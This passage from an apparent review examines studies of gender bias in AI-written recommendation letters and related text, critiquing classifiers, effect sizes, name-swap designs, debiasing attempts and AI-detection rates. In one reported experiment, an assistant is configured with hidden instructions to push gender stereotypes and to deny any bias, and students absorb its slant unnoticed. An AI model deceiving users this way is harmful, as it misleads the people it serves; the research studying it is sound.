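All of those texts came from ChatGPT, so the classifier learned agentic and communal language as ChatGPT writes it and was then used to classify ChatGPT's own letters. It was much less accurate on other material. When Wan and Chang tested it on sentences whose labels people had checked, it was right for 66 percent, while guessing would score around 50. It was also trained on biographies rather than single sentences, and it had no neutral category, so a sentence such as "I have known her for ten years" had to be classified as agentic or communal.

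Random mistakes make a gap look smaller. If the classifier mislabels a third of all sentences, for men and women alike, a true gap of 6 percentage points shows up as 2. Mistakes that depend on gender are more worrying. BERT had learned from public text before the researchers trained it further, and it might be more likely to label a sentence communal when it contains "she". Sun and Peng checked their own software for this kind of error by inserting 50 women's and 50 men's names into the same sentences and comparing how often the software found the event. They corrected the counts where the results differed. The 2023 study describes no such check, although the researchers could easily have swapped the pronouns in the finished letters and run the classifier again.

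### How large the gaps were

The researchers report t statistics, which grow with the number of letters. When two groups have n letters each, the effect size follows from

d = t × √(2 / n)

The effect size for agency in ChatGPT's letters is 10.47 × √(2 / 3,014) = 0.27. In the table, a positive number means letters for men scored higher. The effect sizes for Alpaca assume that its 4,228 letters were split evenly between men and women.

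| Measure | ChatGPT, t | ChatGPT, d | Alpaca, t | Alpaca, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 10.47 | 0.27 | 8.42 | 0.26 |
| Positivity | 5.93 | 0.15 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| Formality | 1.48 | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.09 |

The researchers conclude that both models wrote significantly more formal, positive and agentic letters for men than for women. They used one-sided tests, which look for a gap in only one direction, and counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant. With two-sided tests and the usual threshold of 0.05, the gaps in formality for ChatGPT and in positivity for Alpaca would not be significant.

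The agency gap is the only one above 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's letter would have a larger share of agentic sentences than a randomly chosen woman's about 58 percent of the time. The figure for formality in ChatGPT's letters is 51 percent.

The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems. Stanford's researchers trained Alpaca on answers generated by an OpenAI model related to ChatGPT, so Alpaca may have picked up the pattern from that model.

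Wan and Chang later scored these letters again with a better classifier, which was right 92 percent of the time. The percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones was 4.64 points higher for men. Because the classifier labels every sentence as one or the other, men's letters had about 2.3 percentage points more agentic sentences. For letters of 14 sentences, the length of the one for "Kiril Renner", that is about one more agentic sentence in every three letters.

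It is unclear whether a gap like this would hurt an applicant. Wan and colleagues warn that it could, but they mistakenly say that Madera and colleagues' 2009 study linked gendered language to a higher residency match rate for men. That study was about faculty jobs in psychology. Its readers gave lower ratings for communal language, while agentic language made no significant difference. The classifier can't be used to determine whether communal or agentic language was responsible for the gap in ChatGPT's letters, because it counts every sentence that isn't agentic as communal.

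### Whether invented content makes the bias worse

Language models often add details that their instructions don't support, which researchers call hallucination. The letter for "Renner" begins with an invented writer's memory of meeting her when she was 19. Wan and colleagues asked whether such additions are more stereotyped than the rest of the letter, a pattern they called hallucination bias.

The researchers checked each sentence of a letter against the biography, using a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They counted any sentence that did not follow from the biography as hallucinated. They then compared the shares of formal, positive and agentic sentences among the hallucinated sentences with the shares in the full letter.

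One test checked whether the unsupported sentences in men's letters scored higher than the full letters, and another checked whether those in women's letters scored lower. A low p-value in either test counted as evidence that the model had amplified bias.

| Model and measure | Women: p-value for "lower" | Men: p-value for "higher" | What the two p-values imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, formality | 1.00 | below 0.001 | Higher for both |
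| ChatGPT, positivity | 1.00 | below 0.001 | Higher for both |
| ChatGPT, agency | below 0.001 | 1.00 | Lower for both |
| Alpaca, formality | below 0.001 | 1.00 | Lower for both |
| Alpaca, positivity | 0.99 | below 0.001 | Higher for both |
| Alpaca, agency | below 0.001 | 1.00 | Lower for both |

The high p-values cast doubt on the researchers' reading of the six low ones as significant amplification. In a one-sided test, a p-value near 0.5 means that the scores did not change, and one near 1 means that they moved clearly in the direction opposite to the one tested. ChatGPT's unsupported sentences about women were less agentic than the full letters, but the p-value of 1.00 for men means that the unsupported sentences about them were less agentic too. In every row, the scores of the unsupported sentences moved in the same direction for both sexes.

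A shift that affects both sexes equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. Suppose 60 percent of the sentences in men's letters and 57 percent of those in women's are agentic, and that among unsupported sentences the figures are 50 and 47 percent. The gap is 3 points in both cases, but the test on the women's letters would still give a tiny p-value, which would count as amplification under the researchers' definition.

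The definitions leave almost no room for a negative result, because every possible outcome counts as either bias propagation or amplification. If the unsupported sentences don't differ significantly from the full letter, the result counts as propagation, meaning that the model passed the bias on. Because the test is one-sided, a shift in the unexpected direction also counts as propagation.

The unsupported sentences might differ from the rest for everyone because the method counts opinions and polite closing lines as hallucinations, along with false facts. A biography that lists films and awards doesn't imply that the person is a joy to work with, or that anyone recommends them. Such praise is more positive than an account of a career, and less agentic than a sentence about starring in a film and co-producing it.

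The paper prints pairs of unsupported passages in which a woman has an "easygoing nature" and a man has "natural talent". The researchers picked these by hand, so the examples show only that such pairs exist. To find out whether invention widens the gap between men and women, one would have to compare the gap in the unsupported sentences with the gap in the supported ones. The researchers published their code and data, so anyone could still do this.

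### Newer models

The agency gap in ChatGPT's 2023 letters may be absent or even reversed in current models. Bolzoni and Capraro tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026, though not on letters. They showed each model short phrases in the style of a schoolchild, such as one about a favorite doll or a Superman figure, and asked it to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. They repeated each request ten times.

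Five models showed no significant gender skew. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, matched boyish phrases with girls much less often than girlish phrases with boys. For Gemini, the rates were about 1 percent and 31 percent. Mistral Small 4 showed the opposite pattern, matching boyish phrases with girls about 39 percent of the time and girlish phrases with boys about 16 percent. So did Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its result was no longer significant after the researchers left out three control phrases that stated the child's gender. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a successor to the model that wrote the letters for Kelly and Joseph, both rates were between 9 and 10 percent.

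## ChatGPT letters that differ only in the applicant's name

A biography with a swapped name still contains details about the original person. Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, avoided this by giving ChatGPT only a name and the purpose of the letter. They collected 1,400 letters in the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5, so their results are now mainly useful as a baseline for comparison with newer models.

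The researchers used the 100 most popular men's names and the 100 most popular women's names in the United States over the past century. Five assistants typed in the requests by hand because the researchers worried that ChatGPT might respond differently to a program than to someone using the website. The assistants used a new private browser session for each letter so that one letter couldn't influence the next.

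The researchers used LIWC to count words in 28 categories. Twenty-two come with the program, such as "achievement" and "tentative", and the researchers built the other six. Four of these are word lists: agentic and communal words from the review by Khan and colleagues, and words to include and words to avoid from a university guide for letter writers. The other two each combine two of these lists. Before collecting the letters, the researchers publicly registered their predictions that words from 16 categories would be more common in letters for women's names and words from 12 would be more common in letters for men's names.

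### Six short requests

In the first study, ChatGPT wrote one letter per name for a research position, an early career award and a "kind colleague award". The researchers expected the research position to be neutral, the career award to bring out male stereotypes and the colleague award to bring out female ones. The second study repeated this with longer, 17-word requests. In the table, "stereotyped direction" means the direction the researchers had predicted for the two awards.

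| Purpose of the letter | Significant differences | In the stereotyped direction | Agentic words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research position | 14 | 6 | No significant difference |
| Early career award | 10 | 10 | Fewer for women |
| Kind colleague award | 15 | 13 | Fewer for women |
| Research position in Colorado | 13 | 9 | No significant difference |
| Biological scientist achievement and innovation award | 17 | 11 | More for women |
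| "Hardworking and compassionate colleague" award | 24 | 10 | More for women |

That makes 93 significant differences in about 168 comparisons, where chance would produce about eight, so GPT-3.5 clearly wrote differently for men's and women's names. But only 63 percent of the differences matched the stereotype, and for the two research positions 15 of 27 did, close to an even split.

The differences were fairly large for this field. With 100 letters in each group, a gap is significant at the 0.05 level only if its effect size is about 0.28 or more, at least twice the gaps in the ophthalmology letters. The effect sizes are probably large partly because letters written by one program from one short request resemble each other. When nearly every letter has the same count, even a gap of half a word gives a large effect size.

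No category differed in the same direction for all six requests. The most consistent difference was in "clout", a LIWC score for confident, high-status language. It was higher for women's names in five of the six requests, with a strong effect each time. Letters for women's names also had more social referents (words for people) in five requests, more personal pronouns in four, and more communal words or words to avoid in four.

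Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the high clout scores reflect a paternalistic tone in writing about women. The scores could also come from pronoun use, because LIWC calculates clout partly from social words, which include pronouns such as "she". If GPT-3.5 wrote "she" slightly more often where it would have repeated a man's name, all three scores would rise together, and the three most consistent findings would largely reflect this one difference in pronoun use.

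The achievement category also includes "diligent" and "effort", which most studies of human letters would count as grindstone words. So the additional achievement language for women in GPT-3.5's letters for the longer award requests may have been praise for success or for hard work.

Individual letters can look much more stereotyped than the averages. For the early career award, Abigail's letter praised her humility and called her an "exceptional role model", while Nicholas's described his technical skill and "groundbreaking discoveries". The researchers chose these two excerpts to illustrate the pattern. The title of the Kelly and Joseph study uses "role model" for the man instead.

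### Mary, James and a hundred tries each

The third study tested how much letters vary for a single name. The assistants asked for the early career award letter 100 times each for Mary and James, the most popular names of the century.

Mary's letters were shorter than James's and had more communal words, as expected, but they also had more agentic words. In the first study, the same request produced fewer agentic words for women across 100 names of each sex. An experiment with one name per sex can therefore give the opposite result to one with a hundred, which is a reason to distrust any result that depends on a single pair like Kelly and Joseph.

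The researchers also split each name's letters into four batches of 25 and checked whether the spread of scores differed between batches. All four batches came from the same request, so only one or two of the nearly 30 measures should have differed by chance. Four differed for Mary and 13 for James. ChatGPT's output may have depended on the day or the session. Kaplan and colleagues don't describe how they divided the names among the five assistants. If some assistants or days had more men's names than others, that could explain part of the gap between men and women.

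### What the design rules out

Trix and Psenka weakened the early medical study by choosing some of the words they analyzed after reading the letters. Kaplan and colleagues preregistered their study, so they could not add a word list just because it showed a gap. They disclosed that they departed from their plan by adding a count of total words. They also disclosed dropping a measure of emotional tone because nearly every letter scored 0.99, close to the maximum.

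The researchers predicted more clout in letters for women, so they counted a more authoritative tone in those letters as evidence of the expected bias. The prediction is hard to interpret even though it was registered, because many readers would also have seen bias if the letters for men had scored higher.

The name swap rules out differences between the applicants, but a name signals more than gender. Many people would picture "Dorothy" as older than "Ashley", and names also carry associations with class and ethnicity. If the women's names on a list suggest a different age from the men's, a difference in how ChatGPT describes older and younger people will look like a gender gap.

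*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests these associations directly by giving small models sentences with a blank, such as one about a 45th birthday or one about starting high school, and having each model choose between two names to fill it.

To deal with the problem in their German resumes, Leininger and colleagues took first names from the statistics for people born in 1985, told the models that every applicant was 40, and gave the men and women the same surnames.

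The other limitation is that the prompts are only 11 or 12 words long and contain no details about the applicant, so the program has to invent the discoveries, the humility and the years of work together. This is a good way to find out what GPT-3.5 associated with a name. It is a poor approximation of how a professor would use the program after pasting in a CV and a page of notes, because the letter would then also depend on a lot of other information.

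### Tests of newer models

Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the experiment on a newer model, in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*. In October 2025 they gave GPT-5 30 descriptions of how a letter writer knew an applicant for orthopaedic surgery residency, each in one version about Hannah and one about Eric. They later repeated the experiment with an applicant called Alex and changed only the pronouns, so the two versions no longer differed in anything else a name might suggest.

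The study used four of the lists that Kaplan and colleagues built, along with LIWC's own categories. The figures are percentages of all words, except for clout, which is a score out of 99.

| Measure | Hannah | Eric | Alex, "she" | Alex, "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic words | 2.11 | 2.15 | 2.18 | 2.10 |
| Communal words | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Words to avoid | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
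| Clout | 74.9 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| Personal pronouns | 10.48 | 9.82 | 9.86 | 9.84 |
| Prosocial words | 2.81 | 2.83 | 3.27 | 2.79 |

The stereotyped gaps and the strong clout effect of 2023 have disappeared. Hannah's letters had 0.04 percentage points fewer agentic words than Eric's, a difference of about one word per eight recommendation letters, and slightly fewer communal words.

Mao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's letters contain "systematic" gender differences. They found more auxiliary verbs, communication words and personal pronouns in letters for Hannah than for Eric, and more prosocial words for a female Alex than for a male one. But they ran about 30 tests in each experiment, not counting the two categories that identify the applicant's gender, so one or two results in each should be significant by chance. None of the four differences would survive a Bonferroni correction,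 and none appeared in both experiments.

The sample could reliably detect only effect sizes above about 0.53. It could therefore have missed a gap of 0.1, the usual size in human letters, or one of 0.27, the size of the agency gap in ChatGPT's celebrity letters.

The model and the request had both changed since 2023, so it is also unclear which made the difference. Evidence from an older version of ChatGPT suggests that the request matters. *Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Written Letters of Reference* (2024) tested letters for otherwise identical men and women applying for ear, nose and throat residencies. A calculator of gendered words classed 39.2 percent of the relevant words in women's letters as male-associated, compared with 37.9 percent in men's, a difference well within chance (p = 0.77). So even the older version showed no gap when it had an applicant to write about. By contrast,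 *Bias Perpetuates Bias* (Desai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave ChatGPT almost no information beyond "female" or "male" surgeon, and reported more "compassion" for women and more "skill" for men. However, it had only three letters for each sex, too few to establish a difference.

Nobody appears to have published a name-swap test of recommendation letters written by a model released in 2026. The closest tests use other kinds of text, and their results differ on the direction of the gender gap.

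Leininger and colleagues also compared their resumes with established agentic and communal word lists, and found no consistent gender gap across the models. The classifier used subtler differences in wording to identify the sex of the original name, and was right for 82.5 percent of the resumes edited by GPT-4o mini, 87.7 percent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67 percent of those by the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. The most telling word was *Fachkraft*, a neutral German term for a skilled worker, which the models preferred for women. In men's resumes, GPT-4o mini more often used a gendered word for the same thing, and Gemini used *Profi*, roughly "pro". These differences don't make the praise for women weaker, and an employer would probably not notice them, but a screening program trained on biased decisions could.

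*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) tested essay feedback from six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and resubmitted unchanged essays to measure how much the feedback varied on its own. The feedback contained more questions and exclamations when cues suggested a female student, and more abstract comments and academic vocabulary when they suggested a male student. Implicit cues affected the feedback more than an explicit statement of gender did.

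In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models scored identical resumes in a Japanese setting, and women's names got higher scores overall, by 0.22 standard deviations of the difference within pairs. The advantage was 0.38 for GPT-4o and 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, but only 0.07 and not significant for Llama 3.3. The scores don't show how these models would write about the same people. Bolzoni and Capraro found a similar spread among vendors on their phrase test, so another company's model may not write letters as even-handed as GPT-5's.

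### The name and the rest of the request

When Kaplan and colleagues changed a few words in the request, the gap in agentic language reversed. Other researchers have compared the effects of names and wording more directly.

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, had Llama 3.3, a model from late 2024, write career plans for students based on short biographies. They used 100 men's and 100 women's names and two sets of background instructions, which a company can give a chatbot without its users seeing them. The neutral instructions told the model to suggest careers based only on the student's experience and skills. The biased instructions steered it toward stereotypically male jobs for men and stereotypically female jobs for women.

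| Instructions | Agentic sentences, men | Agentic sentences, women | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61.0% | 59.1% | 0.12 |
| Biased | 63.1% | 28.8% | 1.90 |

With neutral instructions, the name did not make a significant difference, even with 400 essays for each sex. With biased instructions, the gap between men's and women's scores was 18 times as wide, almost entirely because women's scores fell. The biased instructions were an extreme case because they openly asked for stereotypes, but the comparison shows that a name with little effect by itself can have a large effect when the instructions make the applicant's sex relevant.

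A user's writing style can also influence the text, even if the user never mentions gender. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One had features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as hedges, "we" and adjectives like "lovely", and the other was more direct. GPT-4 and three other older models tended to answer the first style in plainer, less formal language. Telling the model to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name had virtually no effect.

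They did not test recommendation letters, and their raters found the rewritten requests somewhat less realistic than real ones. If the result also holds for letters, a professor who types "Maybe we could write something lovely for my student?" might get a plainer letter than a colleague who types "Write a recommendation for my student", whatever the student's gender. Students whose recommenders write that way would then be at a disadvantage.

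*Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, presented at the American Educational Research Association's annual meeting in April 2026, is a study of ChatGPT letters for fictional students. The researchers combined names that suggest a gender or race with qualities usually seen as masculine, such as "analytical", feminine, such as "kind", or a mixture. They analyzed the letters with word lists and by theme, and asked faculty members to guess each student's race and gender. The letters differed with details as small as a last name, which fits the concern that swapping names changes more than gender. The abstract doesn't state the ChatGPT version or give effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether the names or the qualities mattered more.

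In the ear, nose and throat study, changing the applicant's gender did not significantly affect the share of gendered words, but changing the school, the research or the other activities did.

Suppose a professor uses ChatGPT to write letters for two equally good students. In the notes, the professor describes Maria as "kind, reliable and a great help in the lab" and Daniel as "sharp, independent and ran his own project". In the GPT-5 letters, changing the name from Hannah to Eric added about one agentic word in every eight letters. If ChatGPT repeats just "independent" once in Daniel's letter, the professor's notes will have produced a gap about eight times as large.

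Changing only the name can't detect bias in a professor's description of the applicant, because the description stays the same. A model could write identical letters for Maria and Daniel from identical notes, yet write very different letters when the professor's notes describe them in stereotyped ways. Leininger and colleagues suggest that people leave names out of their requests, which would be sensible and easy. It would remove the small part of the gap that comes from the name, but not the part that comes from descriptions such as "a great help in the lab".

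## Machine text compared with human text, and what passes to its users

A language model widens the gender gap in letters only if its letters differ by gender more than the ones people would have written without it. To find out, researchers need to measure both kinds of text the same way. Wan and Chang tried to do this with a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, that covers biographies, student reviews of professors and recommendation letters. It uses the same classifier they used to rescore ChatGPT's celebrity letters.

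### How the benchmark works

To train the classifier, Wan and Chang took sentences from Wikipedia biographies and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one twice, once in agentic and once in communal language. In the example they gave the model, the agentic version describes someone "in charge of people and projects", and the communal version describes someone who is part of a team. Two native English speakers then labeled each rewritten sentence as agentic, communal or neutral. The final label was the majority choice among their two labels and the style requested from GPT-3.5. After Wan and Chang removed ambiguous sentences, 3,724 remained.

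Counting words from published lists labeled only 47 percent of the test sentences correctly, about half the classifier's rate. But the classifier, like the one from 2023, has no neutral category. Also, whether someone ran a team or belonged to one is often a fact about their career rather than the writer's choice of words.

Each prompt is a single line that gives a name, race and gender, plus an age and occupation or, for professors, a department. A prompt might be for a letter about Carmen, a 30-year-old Hispanic female chef. The names came from ChatGPT, five for each combination of race and gender. Of the 5,400 prompts, 2,400 are for letters. Wan and Chang ran them on GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, all small or old models by 2026 standards.

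The table shows how much higher the share of agentic sentences was in text about men than in text about women, in percentage points.

| Text | Written by people | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Professor reviews | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Recommendation letters | No data | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

Wan and Chang conclude that the models' text tends to be more gender-biased than people's. The biographies don't support this, since only Mistral's gap is wider than the human one, and only by a fraction of a point. The two sets also aren't directly comparable, because the human biographies describe real people in 28 professions, whose careers may explain part of the gap. The machine biographies describe invented people, so any gap in them comes from the model.

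The reviews support the claim better. All three models had gaps several times wider than the gap in student reviews from the website RateMyProfessor. But the human figure is an average across departments whose gaps vary widely. Reviews of men were 22 points more agentic in accounting, while reviews of women were 10 points more agentic in fine arts. Those departments had only 20 and 35 reviews of women, respectively. The student and model texts also differ in kind, since nearly 80 percent of the students' sentences were agentic, compared with 33 to 44 percent of the models'.

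There is no human baseline for letters. Wan and Chang instead used the celebrity letters from the 2023 study and listed them under "Human", although language models had written them. Those letters had a 2.3-point gap, about half the gap in letters the three models wrote from one-line prompts. This comparison suggests that a model relies less on gender when given a biography, but it can't show whether models write more biased letters than professors do.

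Text about men was more agentic than text about women in all 36 comparisons, which covered every model, every kind of text and all four racial groups. In letters, all three models used the most agentic language for White people and the least for Black people. GPT-3.5's letters were 59.9 percent agentic for White men, 56.7 percent for Black men, 55.1 percent for White women and 52.3 percent for Black women. The figure for Black women reflects both the race gap and the gender gap, and it is almost exactly what the two gaps add up to, so there is no sign of an extra penalty for the combination. In Mistral's letters, Hispanic women had the lowest share of agentic language.

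### Two attempts to close the gap

Wan and Chang first added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to show no bias in agency across gender or race. They then tried selective rewriting, in which the classifier marks the communal sentences in a finished text and the model rewrites them to sound more agentic.

The table gives their overall bias score for letters, which measures how much the balance of agentic and communal sentences varies between groups. A score of zero means the balance is the same for all groups.

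| Letters by | No fix | Fairness instruction | Selective rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32.7 | 39.1 | 19.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.7 | 86.4 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3 | 44.4 | 33.6 | 13.7 |

The instruction had inconsistent effects. On gender alone, it cut the score for GPT-3.5's letters from 41 to 3 but raised Mistral's from 39 to 90. It worsened the overall score in four of the nine combinations of model and text, while rewriting worsened it in three, none of them for letters.

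These results are noisy because Wan and Chang tested the fixes on only 96 prompts for each kind of text, or 12 for each combination of race and gender. Before any fix, the gender score for Mistral's reviews was 0.05 on these prompts and 36.6 on the full set of 600. Some of the apparent failures and successes are probably due to chance.

A more basic problem is that rewriting can make the letter false. The rewriting prompt includes an example about a lawyer who is "warm and helpful" to her coworkers, and the sample answer credits her with "great leadership in her team", though nothing in the original indicates that she led anyone. The evaluation is also not independent, because the same classifier chooses the sentences to rewrite and scores the result.

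Rewriting isn't designed to make the groups equal. In Mistral's reviews, it raised the share of agentic sentences from 48 to 65 percent for White men and from 38 to 51 percent for Black women, widening the gap from 10 to 14 percentage points.

### Students who wrote with a biased assistant

A biased draft does less harm if the person using it corrects it. In a June 2026 experiment, Hossain and colleagues tested whether students would make such corrections. The researchers used the neutral and biased versions of Llama 3.3 whose own essays they had already compared.

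The participants were 123 students at an English-medium university, 89 of them men and most close to graduating. They worked in a lab without access to other AI tools. Each read a short biography of a recent graduate and wrote that person a career plan, which had to name a suitable occupation. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns, and each described two agentic and two communal experiences. Forty students wrote alone, 41 used the neutral assistant and 42 used the biased one. Those with an assistant had to send it at least three messages, but they wrote the final text themselves.

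The researchers counted an occupation as stereotyped if more than 60 percent of American workers in it were the same sex as the person in the biography. When the assistants wrote essays without students, the biased assistant recommended a stereotyped occupation 74.0 percent of the time and the neutral one 35.1 percent. The table shows what the students wrote.

| Help the student had | Agentic sentences, men | Agentic sentences, women | Stereotyped occupation |
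|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 63.2% | 45.0% |
| Neutral assistant | 67.6% | 64.4% | 39.0% |
| Biased assistant | 72.3% | 48.1% | 71.4% |

Much of the assistant's bias carried over to the students' writing. Students with the biased assistant recommended stereotyped occupations almost as often as the assistant did on its own. Their difference from the neutral group is statistically strong (p = 0.004), but their difference from students who wrote alone (p = 0.024) would narrowly miss significance after correcting for three comparisons. The gap in agentic language between men and women was 24 points, compared with 34 in the assistant's own essays. As in those essays, the wording changed for women but hardly at all for men.

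The students didn't seem to notice. None of the 42 reported anything odd when asked in an optional question, and they rated the assistant's influence on their work no higher than the neutral group did.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that a well-configured assistant may reduce stereotyping below the level of students working alone. The evidence is thin, since it rests on 16 stereotyped occupations among 41 students compared with 18 among 40. The groups were also too small to detect anything but large differences in wording.

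### A default that ignores gender

The neutral assistant treated men and women almost identically, so its 35.1 percent rate of stereotyped essays does not indicate a moderate level of gender bias. It recommended male-dominated occupations to 67.5 percent of both the men and the women, and suggested a female-dominated occupation in only 14 of 800 essays. The rate came out at about a third because a male-dominated recommendation counted as stereotyped for men but not for women.

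This assistant would pass a test that compares men with women, but it steered nearly everyone away from care, teaching and social work, even though half of the experiences in each biography were communal. Some of that steering may be reasonable, since the biographies include a circuit design project and a hackathon win. The equivalent in recommendation letters would be software that makes every applicant sound like a born leader. The wording would not put either sex at a disadvantage, but a residency program looking for a patient, attentive doctor would learn less from the letter.

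### How far career plans resemble letters

The experiment shows that a draft's slant can pass into text that a person signs, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens with letters. The biased assistant had extreme instructions, including one to deny any bias. In 2025, GPT-5 wrote nearly identical letters for men and women, so it would have had little gender bias to pass on. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on peer reviews in German in which neither the assistant's suggestions nor the students' text showed measurable gender bias.

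The tasks also differ, because a career plan asks the writer to choose an occupation, where stereotypes can have the most influence, whereas a letter is usually for a post the applicant has already chosen. The students also knew nothing about the graduate beyond the biography. A professor who has supervised someone for years can spot a false description, but one who barely remembers a student from a large class is in much the same position as the students in the lab.

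Correcting the software may not be enough in either case. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Baumler and Daumé in which people writing stories kept to gender stereotypes even when predictive text suggested words that contradicted them. In the career experiment, students who wrote without AI used a share of agentic sentences that was 12 points lower for women than for men, a gap barely significant at the 0.05 level.

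### How many letters involve AI

Mangold and Ream (2024) found no study of how often people use AI to write letters for professional schools. A few small studies have appeared since then.

In *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications*, Hawthorne, Tamburini and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI detector on letters for applicants the University of Connecticut had invited to interview.

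| Application cycle | Letters | Flagged as possibly AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 231 | 13 (5.6%) |
| 2023–2024 | 179 | 9 (5.0%) |
| 2024–2025 | 250 | 44 (17.6%) |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after most letters for the first cycle would have arrived. The 5.6 percent of letters flagged in that cycle is therefore best read as the detector's error rate. In an earlier test, the same detector misjudged 5 percent of human documents. If it wrongly flags 5.6 percent of human letters and catches every machine letter, the true share of machine letters in 2024–2025 is about 13 percent. The detector did far worse on the applicants' personal statements, flagging 65 percent of them in the first cycle. Hawthorne and colleagues read the later drop to 43.5 percent as a decline in AI use, but ChatGPT can't account for most of the early figure.

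Surveys give higher numbers because they also count people who use AI only occasionally. Farkhondehpour and Begur surveyed 47 hospital physicians at one academic institution for *Hospitalist Perceptions and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*. Thirty-six percent had used AI for a letter at least once in two years, mainly to edit drafts, improve grammar or find a structure. The research organization foundry10 surveyed 425 American high school teachers in early 2024, and 31 percent had used AI for college letters, according to Thacker (2026) in *31% of Teachers Used ChatGPT for College Rec Letters*, a post on the blog of a company that sells essay reviews. Neither survey shows what share of letters involves AI.

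Letter writers also use AI in different ways. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter* describes two professors. Lisa Daniels Torrisi writes notes as bullet points, has Microsoft Copilot turn them into paragraphs and edits the result. Ronald Rodriguez dictates his impressions of a student in no particular order, gets a draft in about 30 seconds and revises it over several rounds. Before using AI, he would change the name and details in an old letter instead of writing a new one from scratch.

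### Whether readers can tell

Preiksaitis, Nash and colleagues (2023) compared faculty promotion letters written by people with letters written by ChatGPT and found them nearly indistinguishable (PsyPost, *ChatGPT-created letters of recommendation are nearly indistinguishable from human-authored letters, study finds*, 2023). Two software detectors each identified the author correctly only half the time.

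Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, studied whether readers like machine letters. They took two real letters for each of seven family medicine applicants and had GPT-3.5 write a third from qualifications in the applicant's personal statement. Eight faculty members, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the letters for quality from 1 to 5. The machine letters averaged 4.14 and the real ones 3.29.

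The human letters averaged 3.63 for applicants whom the program had scored higher before interviews and 2.85 for the others. The machine letters averaged 4.13 and 4.17 for the same two groups. There were only seven applicants, and the raters had been told to judge the letter and not the applicant, but letters that read equally well for everyone do not help a committee choose. However, the AAMC article mentions a Canadian study in which three program directors preferred 13 human letters to ChatGPT's versions.

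Some readers would penalize a writer for using AI. Jonathan Braman, a department chair at Henry Ford Health, told the American Orthopaedic Association (2025) that he would. If readers and software both misjudge who wrote a letter, such readers will also penalize some professors who wrote their letters without AI.

### Archives that mix human and machine wording

The British economics letters date from 2017 to 2021, so their wording is human. An archive that runs past 2022 is a mixture, and a change in its gender gap has two possible causes: the writers may describe women differently than before, or software may have written more of the text. If AI drafts the same share of letters for men and for women, the gap in the archive is

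archive gap = (1 − a) × human gap + a × machine gap

where a is the share of machine-written letters. Suppose that letters by professors have 4 percentage points fewer agentic sentences for women, that machine letters have no gap, and that a is 30 percent. The archive gap falls to 2.8 points. A university that had started bias training in the meantime might credit the training, although no professor had changed how they write about women.

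Uneven use of AI can by itself create a gender gap in wording. Suppose that agentic words make up 2 percent of human letters and 3 percent of machine letters, for men and women alike. If professors use AI for 30 percent of the men's letters and 20 percent of the women's, the averages become 2.3 and 2.2 percent. Researchers often report gaps of about 0.1 points, but this one comes entirely from the difference in AI use.

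The assumption that machine letters use different words is realistic. PsyPost reports that in the promotion letters, the human texts had more words associated with women and the ChatGPT texts had more words associated with men. Which way a mixture of human and machine letters shifts also depends on the model. In the phrase test by Bolzoni and Capraro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched boyish phrases with girls more often than girlish phrases with boys, while Claude Fable 5 made each kind of match about 12 percent of the time. The wording in a program's archive could therefore change from one year to the next because letter writers' software was updated.

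Deleting the letters that a detector flags would not solve this, because detectors miss some machine letters and flag some human ones. If they react to formal or formulaic praise, the deletion could also change the gap. A better approach is to estimate the machine share for a whole group of letters. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) tests such a method on mixtures of human and machine-written press releases in known proportions. The estimate was 2.9 percent when the mixture had no machine text and 27.3 percent when it had 25 percent. Because the error is nearly constant, much of it should cancel out when researchers compare men's letters with women's, though the method would still need to be tested on letters.

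Text written before AI tools were widely available is also a useful baseline. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (Spies, Ratts and Hagemann, 2026) included essays from 2021–2022 alongside those from 2023–2024 so that the detector could be tested on older text. Programs that kept their old letters could do the same.

None of these methods can separate a professor's opinion from the software's phrasing within one letter, and most AI use now seems to happen in letters that mix the two. To separate them, researchers would need both the finished letter and the notes or dictation that the professor gave the program. They could then count the agentic and communal words in each and see which ones the software added.
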